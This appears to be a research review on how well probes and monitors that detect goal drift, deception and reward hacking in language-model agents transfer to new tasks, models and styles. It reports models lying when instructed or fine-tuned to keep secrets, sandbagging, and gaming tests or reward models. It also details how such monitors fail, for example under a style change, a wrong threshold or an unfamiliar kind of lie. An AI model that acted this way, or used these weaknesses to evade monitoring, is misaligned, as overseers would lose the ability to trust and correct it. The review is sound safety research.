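*Goal-Drift Probes* treats failure as a sign that the agent has lost track of its objective. But an agent can succeed with an unintended goal, as the corner-seeking mouse did in training, or fail through lack of ability. A perfect failure detector would miss the first case and give a false alarm in the second. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift more narrowly, as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal, such as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has.

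The probes also learned similar directions for different kinds of failure, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.79 between every pair. *Goal-Drift Probes* interprets this as a single "about-to-fail" direction. If so, the probes can't distinguish an agent that has adopted a new goal from one that is merely stuck.

Some failures are predictable before an agent has had much time to drift. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to stop runs likely to fail early and save computing time. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, their probe for Qwen-2.5-7B predicted eventual failure with an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses linear probes to predict success before a model has generated anything. These probes could be detecting a hard task or a misunderstood instruction, but they can't be detecting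 a change of goal during the run.

A failure predictor can get a high AUROC from task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, gets an AUROC of 0.90, although it uses no information about individual runs. Within each task, all runs get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

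In one study's large datasets, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute an ordinary AUROC compare different tasks or different agents. For one set of coding agents, a predictor using the first five turns scored 0.69 overall but only 0.54 when comparing runs of the same task. After 20 turns, the scores were 0.75 and 0.65. Activation probes were also poor at distinguishing between runs of the same task at early stages.

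This affects how to interpret the result for unfamiliar task types in ALFWorld. Leaving a type out of training stops the probe from memorising how often those tasks fail, but it may still detect that a new task is hard. However, three steps before failure is later in the run than the stages where Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no signal, so the probe may also detect something about the individual run. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would show how much of the signal comes from the run rather than the task's difficulty.

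In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi similarly ask whether probes meant to catch harmful actions in advance identify the coming action or merely describe the prompt and what has happened so far. They report negative results for three methods on three families of models.

A direct test would vary the goal and the outcome separately. Researchers could replace some agents' instructions halfway through a chore and make other agents' chores impossible by removing an object. A detector of changed goals should flag the first group but not the second, even though every agent in the second group fails. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) suggests behavioural labels for drift that researchers did not induce. It measures how far an agent's investments depart from its assigned goal, whether the agent fails to sell holdings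 that no longer serve that goal, and what goal the agent states at the end.

### From one simulator to another

All the transfer tests in the table use ALFWorld, so the commands, the style of the descriptions and what counts as failure stay the same. A probe that learned to recognise ALFWorld's standard reply to an impossible command could pass every test and still fail on a shopping website.

Ruan and colleagues come closer to testing probes across simulators. They studied the same three models in TextCraft and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and added ALFWorld as a harder case. But they trained new probes for each simulator and state that transfer without retraining is untested. They advise updating both the probe and its thresholds on labelled data if the distribution shifts.

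The results suggest that transfer between environments would be difficult. For Qwen3-1.7B, the first-round AUROC was 0.81 in TextCraft but 0.59 in WebShop, where it reached 0.90 only in the third round. Since even a probe trained in WebShop does little better than chance in the first round, a probe that works in TextCraft's first round would probably fail in WebShop's.

In ALFWorld, Ruan and colleagues' probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.815, well below the 0.989 in *Goal-Drift Probes* for a model of the same family and size. Timing may explain part of the gap. Ruan and colleagues make predictions at fixed early rounds, whereas *Goal-Drift Probes* makes them three steps before failure, a point that can be located only after the run has failed.

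*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) also uses two simulators, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, with separate probes for success and failure. It fine-tunes Llama-2-7B separately on runs from each simulator, so moving a probe between simulators would change both the agent's network and its environment.

A clean test across simulators would need:

- The same network, with the same weights, in both. *CAST* (2026) provides a model for this. It trains agents on three games and tests them in ALFWorld and WebShop without further training, using the same interaction loop and changing only the observations and actions.
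- Labels with the same meaning. WebShop's success rate counts only perfect matches, so an agent that buys the right shirt in the wrong size fails, even though it was plainly pursuing its assigned goal. An agent that wanders around an ALFWorld kitchen until time runs out may not have been.
- Several attempts at each task, so that the AUROC can compare runs of equal difficulty.
- Results for the old probe with its old threshold, the old probe with a new threshold, and a new probe trained in the second simulator.

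The last comparison would distinguish a threshold failure from a ranking failure. If the old probe ranks runs badly and the new one ranks them well, the activations still contain a usable signal, but in a direction the old probe did not learn. If neither probe ranks them well, more training data of the same kind may not help, and researchers would have to try other layers, other moments in the run or a non-linear probe.

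## Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

Deception is a more specific warning sign than failure, because an agent that misleads its users about what it is doing may have an aim they would object to. A deception probe could therefore reveal that an agent is pursuing a different aim from the one it presents. Researchers have tested such probes on kinds of deception absent from the probes' training data, with results ranging from near-perfect to worse than guessing.

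### What a lie reveals about an objective

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may simply have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. We could test whether the dog's whining is a habit or a strategy by seeing what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, the whining is more likely a habit.

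Even a strategic lie doesn't prove that a model has a lasting hidden objective. In the insider-trading scenario, a common test for deception probes, a language model plays a trading bot called Alpha. It receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and if it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The model could deny it because of a lasting wish to avoid punishment, or because it is playing Alpha convincingly, in which case the aim may disappear when the conversation ends. To tell which, researchers would need to test whether the model pursues the same aim in other situations.

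A model can also have a hidden objective without lying about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that a model could probably have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Its denial would then be honest, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

### One sentence, two instructions

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The researchers insert each statement as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations but leave out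 the last five tokens, so the remaining text, "The blue whale is the", doesn't show whether the statement will turn out to be true. Because the words are the same under both instructions, the probe has to learn how the instruction changed the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on responses that models wrote themselves, in scenarios that included insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability). The AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, a strong result given how much these scenarios differ from the statements about whales that the probe was trained on.

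They set the threshold using Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat requests unrelated to deception, aiming for false alarms on 1% of its responses. They reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the Alpaca responses, even though the probe scores each response by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

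Pooling tokens across responses can set the threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile is 0. But a threshold just above 0 would flag both short responses, or 2% of the total. Limiting false alarms to 1% of responses would require a threshold above 3, which would miss any deceptive response that scored below that.

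The mistake didn't affect the AUROC, so only the threshold was wrong. Even a correct threshold guarantees a 1% false positive rate only on conversations like those in Alpaca. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so the rate would probably be much higher on a creative-writing website.

A probe trained by the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model lies about itself, but only 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark that pressures the model to deny facts it knows. New probes, each trained on part of one dataset, scored at least 0.993 on the rest of that dataset in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, although a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also exploit that dataset's quirks.

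One example suggests why the original probe did worse than chance on MASK. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role requires lying.

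### Pirates, poets and robots

A change of style alone can make some probes fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual questions that the models were told to answer either honestly or falsely. On new examples in the same style, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight other styles. The table shows the AUROC for some of them.

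| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original style | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Mean of all eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

In every style, the probes for the largest model fail to reliably rank deceptive responses above honest ones. Kumar explains that honest and deceptive instructions also lead to small differences in style, which the probes learn to use. A request to talk like a pirate overrides these differences, and larger models follow it more thoroughly.

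Kumar next added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data.

The extra training styles account for only part of the improvement. For the 27B model, Kumar also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, which seems to have helped more. A probe trained without the extra styles scored 0.485 on the four test styles at the old layer and 0.921 at the new one. Adding the extra styles raised the score by another 0.062. The gain was larger on sarcasm, where the 27B probe improved from 0.793 to 0.932. The 4B probe trained without the extra styles also did better in this experiment than in the first, scoring 0.92 instead of 0.78 on the same four styles.

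The probes also may not have detected lies at all. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked, the probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated real lies from honest ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both comparisons. The probes were apparently detecting the instruction to deceive. This could still be a useful measure of intent, but an agent with its own hidden objective wouldn't have received such an instruction.

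### Four ideas about how a model encodes deception

Kumar compares four hypotheses:

- Deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations, so one probe should work everywhere.
- It occupies a small subspace, in which different kinds of deception point in different directions.
- It occupies a cone, which is like a subspace except that the opposite of a deceptive direction isn't also deceptive.
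- Probes really detect entropy, meaning how uncertain the model is about its next word.

The results gave little support to the entropy hypothesis. The correlation between probe scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing everything that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The test of the cone hypothesis was inconclusive.

One of Kumar's reasons for rejecting a single deception direction is not good evidence against one. Probes limited to the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five components scored above 0.90. But the direction with the most variation need not be the one that best indicates deception. An ordinary linear probe also reads a single direction, that of its weights, and Kumar's linear probes scored at least 0.998.

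The better evidence is that probes often failed on other kinds of deception. The table shows the AUROC for the 27B model.

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Reversing the output of the probe that scored 0.15 would give 0.85, but knowing when to reverse it would take labelled examples from the new dataset. Retraining the probes at the layer that was best for the target dataset didn't help on average, so the choice of layer doesn't explain these failures. (In this follow-up test, Kumar gives an average of 0.60 for the original probes on unfamiliar datasets, while the table implies 0.42, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.)

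### Keeping only the directions that transfer

Perhaps the training data contains a signal that would transfer, but the probe gives more weight to another that works better in training. Suppose a layer has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the role-play training data, deceptive responses score 3 higher than honest ones on a "theatrical tone" feature and 1 higher on a "contradicts what the model knows" feature. The best linear probe weights them 3 to 1 and has an AUROC of 0.99. In a new setting where tone is uninformative, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.59. A probe using only the second feature would have an AUROC of 0.76 in both settings.

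Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find such features in Llama 3.1 8B. Their training data was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play dataset, and the test data came from sandbagging and two versions of insider trading, called Report and Confirm. They proceeded as follows:

1. Average the activations at layer 15 over each response, and rescale them using the mean and standard deviation of the role-play data.
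2. Find the principal components of the role-play activations and keep the 100 that account for the most variation.
3. Choose a subset of these components.
4. Train a probe on the role-play data using only that subset, then test it on the other datasets.

Probes trained directly on each target dataset with all 100 components scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so step 2 hadn't discarded the signal.

The first of the two main methods tried for choosing the subset was a greedy search, which starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on the target dataset. It stops when no remaining component would raise AUROC by more than 0.001, and it selected 8 to 15 components on average. The search needs labelled data from the target, so it shows what a well-chosen subset can achieve but doesn't solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar deception.

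The second method used no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how well the difference would generalise. No component scored above 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in both runs.

| | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
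| Probe on all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On Insider Trading Confirm, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, and most selection methods made little difference. The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on Report but only 25% on sandbagging, the least familiar target. Choosing the 19 components with the most variation worked much worse on both. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe was no better than using all the activations, which is consistent with the probe relying on features specific to role-play.

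These results come from one model and one training dataset. The greedy search needs labelled target data, and it did no better than a new probe trained on such data. The language model's choices are more useful in practice because they require no target labels.

### Transfer between models and languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much wider transfer. Nyoma uses relative representations to translate between the activations of different networks. Each model processes the same 48 neutral prompts, and a new activation is represented as a list of its cosine similarities to the 48 resulting activations. These lists have the same length and meaning for every model, even if the models' layers differ in size.

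Nyoma collected honest answers and lies about 24 facts from three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). When a role-play instruction specified the falsehood, probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. Nyoma also tried a bluffing game in which the model has to invent its own lie. When both the model and the format changed between training and testing, the average was 0.821. A probe trained on English lies told by Qwen scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

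The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so a probe could do well by detecting length. Nyoma checked this by padding the honest prompts with filler. The results for other languages didn't change, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUROC for a Qwen probe tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the drop may reflect a flaw in the control rather than in the probe. Still, only one of the three pairs of models clearly passed this check.

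The models in these transfer tests had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all of them lied about simple facts because they were instructed to. The language test, for example, used only facts about capital cities. It shows that a probe can recognise the same kind of lie in another language, which is easier than recognising a different kind of lie.

### One signal or several?

Kumar's style experiment and Nyoma's results suggest that different kinds of deception share a signal, which narrow training data can obscure. If so, training on more varied data should eventually produce a general deception probe. Natarajan and colleagues argue instead that deception comes in several kinds, and that organisations should decide which ones worry them and build a probe for each.

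Researchers wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing and concealment, and trained a probe on each pair. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The best single probe, chosen on a separate validation set, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

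The last figure overstates how well the specialised probes perform, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best one after seeing the results. As a check, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also created a test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three kinds expected by chance, and it beat the original probe for 12. Specialisation therefore helps, but many of the probes did well on some kinds, which suggests that the probes also detect a shared signal. Even the best specialised probes reached only 0.697 on the MASK facts and 0.657 on sandbagging.

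Many probes may instead detect things that happened to accompany truth in their training data, rather than a general or specific signal of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Many also closely tracked features such as whether the model was following its instructions or how likely its response was.

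The two sides mostly rely on different tests. Kumar tested the style-augmented probes on new styles of the same instructed lies, not on role-play or MASK, and the lies in Nyoma's work were all false answers to factual questions. The probe failures that suggest there are several kinds of deception involve social pressure and sandbagging. Simple lies could easily share a signal that is absent in those cases.

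The components that Yoo and Skapars found only slightly support a shared signal. Just five were useful for more than one target, and three or four would be expected if the greedy search had picked at random. But several components can carry similar information, so a small overlap doesn't rule out a shared signal.

Different kinds of deception may have no shared mechanism for a probe to detect. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play many discovered attacks without containing any feature that represents them, because each one results from its search for good moves. A probe might then find nothing in common inside the program, even if someone watching the games would see a clear pattern.

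### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments use instructed lies because models rarely lie otherwise. When Nyoma put social pressure on Qwen without telling it to lie, Qwen gave in on only 1 of 27 facts it knew. Kumar abandoned a sandbagging dataset because the models seldom agreed to fail on purpose.

Training a probe on text the model didn't write may also cause problems. Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarises a comparison of four kinds of training data: responses the model gave naturally, responses it gave because of an incentive, responses it gave on instruction, and text from elsewhere. Probes for behaviours that are obvious from the text generalised well across these, but probes for deception and sandbagging were prone to domain shift. The recommended check is to test a probe on responses the model gave because of an incentive.

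The largest collection of test cases is Liars' Bench, from Kretschmar and colleagues (2025). According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models in seven datasets. In one dataset, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a question. A probe trained on contrasting instructions missed these lies, and so did a probe that read the model's activations as it answered "No" when asked whether it had been deceptive. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it missed these lies too, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench detected them.

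*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes two other datasets that test different lies. In the first, a model picks a different answer under the threat of harm than it does in neutral conditions. In the second, it contradicts its established description of itself. The labels for the first are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers in the Llama 3.3 70B examples, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest responses. In an earlier version of this dataset, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B would give a wrong answer to a question about viruses and then explain that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Because it disclosed this, it was probably not trying to deceive the user.

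To get lies without instructions, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to keep a secret. For example, one version treated the user as female, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only the lies that the model's written reasoning contradicted. They then tested three detectors: the original instruction-pair probe, a "did you lie?" probe that reads the activations as the model answers that question, and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table shows median results for instructed and trained lies.

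| | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe showed both kinds of failure. Its AUROC fell, and with the threshold from Alpaca it did little better than guessing. A new threshold would help only a little. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68.

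Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender secret as an instruction to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned to lie. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were evident from that reasoning.

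More varied training instructions didn't solve the coverage problem either. When Cooney and colleagues trained the probe on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on instructed lies, its median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy improved for some models and got worse for others.

All three detectors in the table had already been retrained on instructed lies for each of the 13 models. Refitting a probe to a new network therefore isn't enough if it is still trained on the same kind of lie.

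## Reward-hacking detectors moved from one task to another

A coding agent that rewrites a failing test to make it pass has hacked its reward even if it doesn't lie about it, so a deception probe could miss the hack. Reward-hacking detectors target the exploit itself. But exploits in different tasks may have little in common, so it isn't obvious what a detector trained on one task should detect in another.

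### Three ways to earn an undeserved score

A model rewarded in training for answers that people liked may agree with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. To catch this behavior, called sycophancy, a detector has to detect that the answer depends on the user's opinion instead of the facts. A model may also pad its answers because longer ones tend to score higher, so a detector has to distinguish answers that need their length from those that don't. In a coding task, the model might write a program that returns the expected outputs of the visible tests without solving the problem, which researchers call code gaming. To catch this, a detector has to check whether the program would fail on other inputs.

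All three involve a gap between score and purpose, which a detector can measure directly if it has access to both. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six statistical detectors for game-playing and robotic agents. One compares the reward an agent earned with a separate measure of the true objective, such as energy efficiency for a simulated robot. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the system's alarms were genuine, and it caught 81.7% of the hacking. However, the thresholds came from the same pool of environments, so these results don't show how well the detectors would work in a new one.

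Someone also has to define the true objective again for each environment. Checking for flattery requires a correct answer for comparison, checking for padding requires a good reference summary, and checking for code that games its tests requires a set of hidden tests. Where such a measure is easy to obtain, developers could use it as the reward, so detectors are most useful where it isn't.

A detector without this measure has to rely on something else that the forms of reward hacking share. Flattery and padding both make an answer look more helpful to whoever judges it, whereas code gaming only has to satisfy a program that compares outputs. We might therefore expect a detector to transfer between flattery and padding but not between either of them and code gaming.

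### Flattery, padding and code gaming

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested all of these combinations in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their detector is a small neural network that estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. It reads the activations of the reward model, the network that scores answers during training, rather than those of the model that writes the answers.

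The genuine examples were answers that people had preferred and that also passed a check specific to the task. The exploitative ones came from a model trained to find flaws in the reward model. Some of that model's high-scoring answers were simply good, so Beigi and colleagues kept only those with a high value of

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the new answer's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred answer and a rejected one. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and from the rejected answer to the new one. If the rejected answer scores 0.4, the preferred one 0.8 and the new one 1.0, then G is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. S is then 0.4 if C is 0.2, but only 0.05 if C is 0.9. An answer therefore counts as an exploit if it beats the preferred answer for what seem to be different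 reasons. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures that lie in the direction of the preferred answer.

They trained one detector on each form of hacking and tested it on all three. The table shows the AUROC.

| Trained on | Flattery | Padding | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

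The flattery and padding detectors each work almost as well on the other form of reward hacking as on their own. Detectors moved to or from code gaming rank responses not much better than chance. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, then at a 10% false positive rate the code gaming detector would catch about 55% of code gaming, and the flattery detector about 16%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that training on either flattery or padding covers both reasonably well, and that code gaming probably needs its own training data.

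They also plotted the reward model's activations for exploitative answers in two dimensions. Flattery and padding occupied nearly the same region, while code gaming formed a separate cluster nearby. They interpret this as a sign that code gaming works by a different mechanism, but the plot contained only exploitative answers, and programs would probably be separate from prose even without cheating. The flattery detector may have failed on code gaming because it was never trained on code, rather than because the hacks differ. One could test this with a coding task in which the user insists on a wrong fix, since agreeing with the user would be flattery about code.

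### Suppressing hacks with a weak detector

Beigi and colleagues claim in the abstract that a detector trained in one domain "helps suppress exploits in others", which is more than the table shows. They add in the introduction that it can also detect them. The evidence for suppression comes from training runs in which they multiplied each reward by Aᵞ, where A is the detector's probability that the answer is genuine and γ is 3 for code and 2 for flattery and padding. The table compares these runs with ordinary training and with training that penalizes drift from the starting model.

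| | Flattery rate | Answer length (tokens) | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.2% | 148 | 4.2% |
| Ordinary training | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Drift penalty, no detector | 58.3% | 268 | 48.5% |
| Flattery detector | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padding detector | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code-gaming detector | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

The flattery detector reduced code gaming by 13 percentage points, but the drift penalty achieved the same reduction without any detector, so the result may not reflect transfer. Even a detector that can't recognize hacking might reduce it. If it gave every answer a probability of 0.5, then with γ = 3 every reward would shrink to an eighth of its size. The small drift penalty also used in these runs would then count for more relative to the reward and keep the model closer to its starting point, where it rarely hacked. A control run with shuffled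 detector scores would show how much of the reduction comes from detection.

The evidence therefore supports the broader claim well for flattery and padding, where each detector did much better than the penalty when tested on the other form of reward hacking. For code gaming, the AUROC better indicates whether a detector needs retraining.

### Models that learned to hack by degrees

The task can also stay the same while the model changes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless-looking tasks with answers that exploit the scoring method.

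Their monitor works in four steps:

1. Record the model's activations at several layers for each token.
2. Convert them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at once.
3. Estimate with a linear classifier the probability that each token came from the hacking version.
4. Average over tokens and layers, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

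Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions of the model whose training data was 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. They treated GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the correct label. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of hacks caught.

| Hacking examples in training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
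| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor mostly did about as well on the mixtures as on the full hacking version, although it was noticeably worse on Llama with 5% or 10% hacking examples. This suggests that a developer may not need a new monitor every time some bad data gets into a model's fine-tuning. But the shift is mild, since each mixture lies between two versions that the monitor had already seen, with the same underlying network. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would do on a new task.

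F1 also depends on how common hacking is. If 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89. The monitor also learned to recognise which version produced a token, not whether the answer was a hack, so it may be detecting traces of fine-tuning on that dataset rather than hacking. Its average score rose with the share of hacking examples, which fits either explanation. Comparing hacked and honest answers from the same mixed version would help distinguish them.

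The best time to read the activations also varied between models. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the hacking signal was strongest early on in Llama but towards the end in Qwen. A monitor that stopped after the first few tokens to save time would work better on Llama than on Qwen.

### From coding tasks to written answers

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did change the task in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They started with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with corrupted tests that a model can pass only by cheating. The honest response is to submit a correct program that fails the tests. They used 103 runs of Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which ended in a hack. A language model labelled the sentences in which Qwen moved towards a hack or declined one.

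From 24 of the hacking runs, Meek and colleagues computed a "hacking direction" u, roughly the difference between the average activations for hacking and for declining. The projection of an activation h onto this direction, p = u · h, can serve as a monitor. They found that p was volatile shortly before a hack and suggest that its maximum may be a better warning than its average. A monitor that averages over tokens, such as Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor, could miss a short spike. For example, if 10 tokens score 0.9 and the other 490 score 0.1, the average is 0.116.

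The direction can also be used to steer the model by changing its activations as it runs. Subtracting 6u from each activation during reasoning reduced the hack rate in the coding tasks from 27% to zero. Another method, capping, changes an activation only if p is above a threshold. With a threshold of −8, the hack rate was 3%.

Meek and colleagues then applied the directions from coding to 400 written tasks from School of Reward Hacks. Activations were distributed differently on these tasks, so the researchers used 91 tasks to choose new thresholds and steering strengths and kept 309 for testing. Without steering, the model hacked in 42% of cases. Subtracting 24u, three times the largest amount used for coding, reduced this to 28%. Their best result was 6%, but this required optimising the direction again with target sentences suited to written tasks. With that direction, 11% of answers were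 degenerate, compared with 4% without steering.

These results show that mitigation can transfer to a new task, but they don't show that detection does. Steering by a fixed amount can work even if the direction doesn't distinguish hacks from honest answers in the new task. Suppose hacks and honest answers both have an average projection of 5. Subtracting 24u moves both averages to −19, which might make the model less likely to take any shortcut, while the AUROC of p stays at 0.5. Capping depends on the projection, but a low enough cap changes nearly every token and so resembles steering by a fixed amount. Meek and colleagues also note that the "decline" end of their direction is partly associated with finishing the task, so steering may affect more than the model's tendency to cheat.

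The need for new thresholds suggests that a monitor moved from coding to written tasks would have at least a threshold failure. Researchers could test for a ranking failure too by computing p for the answers the model gave without steering and measuring how well p separates the 42% that were hacks from the rest.

### Games with planted hacks

The labels in the last two experiments came from language models, which make mistakes. In the coding runs, the hacking labels agreed with human labels with an F1 of 0.784, so a detector could disagree with a label and be right. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat in text-based games from the TextArena collection. The agent has access to a simulated file system that contains the planted hacks, and a fixed rule records whenever it uses a hack.

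| Planted hack | Games | Event recorded | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 13 | Agent reads the solution file | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | 5 | Agent exploits the bug | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | 8 | Agent reads them | 17.5% |
| Opponent's input | 8 | Agent adds text to it | 3.8% |

The hack rates are averages over 12 models, which each played three-game series. A model's rate for one hack did not predict its rate for another well. For instance, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but added text to the opponent's input in fewer than 6%.

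Roth and colleagues used the games to compare models, but researchers could also use the same labels to test how well detectors transfer. Five of the games, including Wordle and Sudoku, contain both a hidden solution and a bug. Researchers could train a detector on runs where agents read the solution in Wordle, then test it on the same hack in Sudoku and on a different hack in Wordle. These two tests would separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of changing the hack, which the comparison between flattery and code gaming could not do.

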